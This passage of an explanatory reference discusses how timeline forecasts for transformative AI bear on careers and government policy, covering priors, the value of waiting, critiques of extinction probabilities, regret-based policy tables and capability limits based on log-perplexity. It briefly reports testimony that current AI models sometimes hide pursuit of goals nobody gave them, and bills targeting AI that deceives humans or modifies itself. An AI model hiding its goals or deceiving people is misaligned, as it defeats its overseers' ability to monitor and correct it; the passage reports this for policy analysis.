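The formula also assumes that the prior and the model make unrelated errors. Someone who shortens their prior because of METR's chart, and then combines it with a model that extrapolates the chart, counts the same evidence twice. The combined estimate is also always more certain than either input, even when the two are far apart. If a careful prior centres on 15 years and a supposedly precise model gives three, it may be more sensible to suspect that one of them is badly wrong than to settle confidently on a date in between.

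Karnofsky's argument bears on careers too. Some donors had told GiveWell that preventing extinction is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success makes it the best cause, and people sometimes justify leaving a degree for AI safety in the same way. Suppose the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates the value at X with an error that is also about X. The combined estimate is then:

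X ÷ (X² + 1)

The adjusted estimate is about 0.1 when the claimed value X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100, so a more extravagant claim counts for less. This result assumes that the error grows in step with the claim and that the prior makes huge values almost impossible. Neither assumption has to hold for AI safety work. Still, someone who leaves a degree for it should have evidence that the particular job will help, because high stakes can't replace that evidence.

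### Choosing the prior

The prior is the hardest part to defend. BeerAdvocate at least knew the average score across all beers on its site, but Karnofsky pointed out that the site had no formal reason to add ten imaginary reviews instead of one or 100. He recalled that when it reduced the number, obscure beers overtook the famous ones. For a deworming charity, it isn't even clear whether the average should cover other deworming charities, health charities or all charities.

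Choosing a prior is even harder for transformative AI, because it has never happened. A prior could come from surveys of researchers, the history of other technologies, or how long people have been trying to build AI, and these give different answers. Moving the centre of the prior from 15 years to 30 changes the combined estimate from 6.7 years to 9.5 if the model is as uncertain as the prior, and from 11 to 19 if the model's error is twice as large as the prior's. People can also choose the prior's width to suit the conclusion they want, since a narrower prior gives the model less weight.

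It helps to try several priors and compare the results with the cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, none of the estimates in the table would change the decision, so the person doesn't need to settle on a prior. With a cut-off of 30%, the decision depends on whether they assume an equal error or a doubled one, and they should admit that they are relying on a judgement they can't really support.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that a shakier estimate should get less weight than a firmer one with the same stated probability, even if someone has already adjusted it for its shakiness. This is hard to justify for a single choice that can't wait, because two 50% chances give the same average result. But new evidence is more likely to change the shakier estimate, which matters a great deal if the decision can wait or be undone.

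### Reversibility and waiting

Defenders of acting on short timelines are right that most of the changes people describe can be undone, though some cost more than these defenders suggest. Someone who plans to save the same amount every year for 35 years, at 5% growth after inflation, loses about 26% of their final savings by skipping the first five years. They could catch up by saving 36% more in every remaining year, but they may also lose their employer's contributions for the years they skipped.

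A student who takes a year's leave can come back more easily than one who withdraws, and will learn from the first job outside university whether the new career suits them. Postponing children can be harder to reverse. A two-year delay may make little difference to a couple in their twenties, but a couple around 40 may no longer be able to have children afterwards. Someone who decided in 2020 to wait until the outlook was clearer would now have been waiting for six years.

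When a decision can wait, the value of waiting can be calculated. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 40%, which is the cut-off for the plan with B = 2 and C = 3. Starting that plan today gains nothing on average. Now suppose new evidence will move the probability to either 20% or 60% within a year, with equal chances. At 20% the plan gains 1 on average, and at 60% the person can drop it and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5, minus any loss caused by the delay. For the plan with B = 9 and C = 1, waiting gains nothing, because the plan is worthwhile at either probability.

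Timeline forecasts change fast enough that it matters whether a decision can be reversed. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier within 19 months, which is less than half the length of a typical American degree. A student who left university when the dates were early, and regretted it when they moved later, would have done better to take a leave of absence. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* similarly argues that young people need not worry too much about their exact savings rate, since they can revise it as they learn more.

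But waiting is worse for people who would be working on the problem itself. If transformative AI is three years away, someone who waits a year for better evidence loses a third of the time they had to help. Waiting also requires knowing what to wait for. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, one person advised anyone whose forecast spans a very wide range of dates to live normally until there were strong signs that AI was five to ten years away, and then to switch from long-term saving to enjoying the money sooner.

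The same person had no great answer when asked what such a sign would look like, but pointed out that machines were still far from human level at cooking, warehouse work and driving. Progress on those tasks would be a poor signal for the forecasts discussed here, in which AI automates research before it reaches human level at tasks like cooking. Measured speed-ups in AI research would be better signals, as would results from METR-style tests on work that has no automatic check. A person who intends to wait should write down beforehand which result would change their mind, and by when. Otherwise they are likely to keep waiting whatever the results are.

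## Policy decisions based on timeline models

A government that acts on a bad forecast harms other people, including those who reject the forecast, whereas someone who leaves university because of one mostly harms themselves. Governments also usually take years to act. Timeline forecasts have reached senior American politicians since 2025, but it's hard to identify a decision that any of these forecasts changed.

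### What politicians have read and done

The most senior known reader of AI 2027 is probably JD Vance, the American vice president. He appeared on the columnist Ross Douthat's podcast soon after Kokotajlo did, and told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." One critic thought the interview showed that AI 2027 had failed, because Vance treated a pause in AI development as something that might help China win. Someone else replied that American policymakers had seen new technology as a race with China for more than a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president would even call a pause conceivable. Both were discussing the scenario's story, and neither suggested that its dates affected anything the administration did.

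In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A week later he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord includes voluntary safety standards and independent audits, and that Trump also plans a ten-person oversight board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Voluntary audits make sense under almost any timeline, so the accord isn't evidence that the White House acted on a forecast. In spring 2020, by contrast, White House officials cited a COVID-19 model to explain a specific decision about distancing.

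Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the accord. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) put the chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%, which he called a personal guess. He asked for much more transparency about AI companies and wanted them to spend less of their computing power on AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half.

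Transparency would be useful whether automated research is two years away or twenty. The cut in computing power would be expensive, and the case for it is much weaker if automation is far off. A model can still help evaluate the cut even if nobody trusts its dates. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, cutting research computing power to a fifth would immediately slow algorithmic progress to about a third of its previous rate. That estimate depends on a guess about how much computing power matters, but not on when AI will automate research. The date given in the testimony changed six weeks later, when Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, moved their forecast to 2027.

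A warning that wasn't based on a model had a more visible effect. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", several current employees publicly agreed with him and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). House leaders didn't share the urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats talked about tackling AI in 2027 if they won. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

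Most of the bills that members of Congress have proposed don't depend on a date for transformative AI. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (2026), Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and to ban superintelligence altogether.

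Arguments for acting quickly depend on timing. Late in 2026, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, urged Congress to act decisively because the threat from automated AI research is "time-sensitive". Lifland and colleagues explicitly tie urgency to a date. They write that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, because companies are not on track to align such an AI with human intentions. Someone who thinks 2027 is far too early could accept everything they say about alignment and still not think a pause or slowdown is urgent.

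### The case against using the numbers

The most thorough argument against using such probabilities in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models therefore has to justify the restriction to the people who lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

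A forecaster can use past cases, as an insurer does when it sets a premium from the accident records of similar drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of earlier events that resemble the one in question. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn much from either about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecast can also rest on a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts that assume a machine needs about as much computation as a brain, and call those assumptions far more tenuous than the ones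 behind the asteroid estimates.

Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster must rely on a track record. A good record on elections or wars may not carry over to extinction, and scoring forecasts is also a very poor way to detect exaggerated small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

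That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the rare events, so most of the noise would cancel and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, which is still more than anyone is going to score.

The actual estimates vary enormously. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100:

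| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these numbers are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They also doubt that policymakers can use the numbers properly. They think experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, which policymakers then interpret just as vaguely. Lina Khan, for example, described herself as a techno-optimist when she was head of the Federal Trade Commission because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

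This argument is about extinction and applies only partly to timeline models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for lower-stakes policy, such as preparing for economic disruption, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they object that the milestones are often badly defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

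METR's trend line does fairly well by these standards because it predicts something people can measure within months. A forecast date for the automated coder does worse because it also depends on an untested threshold. Forecasts of the step from automated coder to catastrophe have no track record. The case for a pause depends on all three, so a good record on time horizons can't justify a pause by itself.

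A reader of the essay raised the best objection to its conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it's unclear how they know that restrictions would increase it. The reader suggested requiring that policies also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable rule for a liberal state, but it only determines who has to make the argument and doesn't make transformative AI any more likely to arrive late.

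Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, the baseline is what happens if nobody intervenes, but AI has no natural baseline because companies already work on making their products controllable. Timeline forecasts have a slightly clearer baseline than extinction forecasts, because the AI Futures Project at least specifies that its dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

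### The case for acting on a rough forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) compares its scenario to the American military's war games over Taiwan. Officers can learn from a war game that they would run out of missiles in the third week, even if they don't believe that a war will start in a given year. On this view, an official can use *AI 2027* to find out what the government would lack in a crisis, such as a way to check a company's claims about its own models. Preparing for such a crisis requires only that an early date be plausible, which is about as much as the published model could show.

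The analogy supports preparation but not a pause, and it works better with many scenarios than with one. Military planners run a game repeatedly with different assumptions, while most people who read AI 2027 read a single story. Some readers took it mainly as a warning about falling behind China, which its writers didn't intend. Kokotajlo has since applied the approach to a proposal for the United States and China to adopt extreme transparency about AI research to stop a race between them. A Lawfare podcast describes the method, called "scenario scrutiny", which tests a proposal by writing out in detail how it would work in practice.

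Waiting for a better model is also risky. Good models take time to build and test, and if timelines are short, the evidence that would convince a sceptic may arrive too late to act on. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the superhuman AI researcher was about the end of 2028. The Congress elected in November sits from January 2027 to January 2029, so by that forecast a law passed in its final weeks would have about an even chance of coming too late.

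Forecasters also respond to the complaint about false precision by arguing that the public can later check whether a numerical forecast was right, but can't prove an official wrong for warning that AI could be dangerous "soon".

Governments, like people planning careers in AI policy, need to prepare differently for short and long timelines. If transformative AI is a few years away, a government has to use the agencies and legal powers it already has and make deals with the few companies at the frontier. If it is thirty years away, the government has time to train specialists, fund research and negotiate treaties. A government that splits its effort between the two could end up with a weak emergency plan and an underfunded institution.

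### Testing a policy against many timelines

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for choices like this. Water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for climate change. Analysts start with a proposed policy and run it through hundreds or thousands of different futures, instead of first agreeing on the best model and then finding the best policy for it. They record where the policy fails, look for a simple description of those failures, and then change the policy to prevent them.

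The invented timeline model from the start of this reference is enough for a small version. It has three thresholds (100, 1,000 and 10,000) and three doubling times (four, six and nine months). Combining each pair with steady doubling, and then with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, gives 18 futures. Suppose a government wants a working inspectorate for AI companies before the milestone arrives:

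| Time to build the inspectorate | Too late under steady doubling | Too late under accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 of 9 futures | 7 of 9 futures |
| 2 years | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

With accelerating growth, the four-year plan succeeds only if the first doubling takes nine months and the threshold is at least 1,000. The two-year plan succeeds in almost every case. The government can therefore learn that speeding up the inspectorate matters a great deal, even though METR's data don't yet show which curve is right.

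Nobody has said how likely each of the 18 futures is, so ten failures don't mean a 56% chance of failure. The method also misses any failure that none of the timeline models includes, such as a company keeping its best AI system secret from the inspectors.

Analysts can choose between policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available one for the timeline that actually occurs. In this example the scores are invented, and higher is better:

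| Policy | AI in 2 years | In 10 years | In 30 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict development now | 10 | 2 | −6 | 12 |
| Build inspections and the power to halt training | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Wait for stronger evidence | −10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

Waiting has a regret of 20 if AI arrives in two years, because it scores −10 when restricting would have scored 10. Building inspections has the smallest maximum regret. To choose by expected value instead, the government needs probabilities, and the answer depends on whose it uses:

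| Probability of 2, 10 and 30 years | Restrict | Build | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | **6.8** | 5.3 | −5.6 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2.0 | **5.8** | 1.0 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | −4.0 | 3.1 | **4.9** |

Three forecasters who agree on every score would still recommend three different policies because their forecasts differ. Minimising the largest regret does not require choosing between their forecasts, which is attractive when the forecasts are this weak.

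But the regret rule avoids the argument by ignoring probability. If AI had a 1% chance of arriving in two years, a 1% chance in ten, and a 98% chance in thirty, waiting would have an expected value of 5.8, compared with 2.1 for building inspections, and the regret rule would still choose inspections. Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguments that, like Pascal's wager, multiply a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous harm. The regret rule makes this problem worse, because an analyst can enter −1,000 in one cell without giving any probability.

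The worry about compromises concerns one cell of the first table, the score of 5 for building inspections if AI arrives in two years. The option looks good because of that score. If inspectors couldn't be ready by then, the score might be −8, the option's largest regret would rise to 18, and immediate restrictions would be the best choice under the regret rule. A government should therefore find out how quickly the moderate option would start to work before adopting it as the safe one.

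### Acting on measurements instead of dates

A government or company can also commit to act when AI reaches a measured level of capability, whenever that happens. Sanders and Casar's bill does this in part. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as being able to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. These characteristics need careful definitions. Kokotajlo told the Senate that today's AIs sometimes hide that they are pursuing goals nobody gave them, so a ban on any system that can deceive humans might already apply to existing models.

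OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed something more measurable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well OpenAI's models predict text before they receive any further training. The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Pachocki wants companies to adopt "common limits", based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, and lower values mean better predictions. A value of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one half.

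Log-perplexity misses much of the progress in what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that log-perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Time horizons grew enormously in those years, and a limit set just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have stopped almost none of that growth.

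Companies' scores aren't comparable yet either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the second divides it into 20% more tokens. If the first scores 0.84, the second scores 0.70 and looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters rather than tokens would fix this, though the companies would still need to use the same test text.

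Other measures are closer to what people fear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These are harder for outsiders to check. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's research speed-up but not most of its evidence. A legal limit would need evidence that a regulator could defend in court. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access its own risk assessors have. But as Kinniment and colleagues warned, capabilities are getting harder to measure, even with full access.

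Even with a perfect measure, whoever chooses the limit has to forecast where dangerous capabilities will appear. Pachocki leaves the first limit to a future industry standard. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

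A limit also has to leave enough time to respond. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. If companies need a year to build and test a better way of monitoring AI, they now have to start when log-perplexity is about 0.16 above the limit. Someone planning in 2025 would have used the old rate and thought 0.02 was enough.

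The forecast needed here is much more modest than a date for transformative AI. It covers one measured quantity over about a year, and the estimate of 0.156 a year can be checked against OpenAI's next few models. Toby Ord suspects that part of the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, so it would be sensible to plan for a range of rates. Starting a year's work on monitoring too early does far less harm than starting it after the limit has passed.
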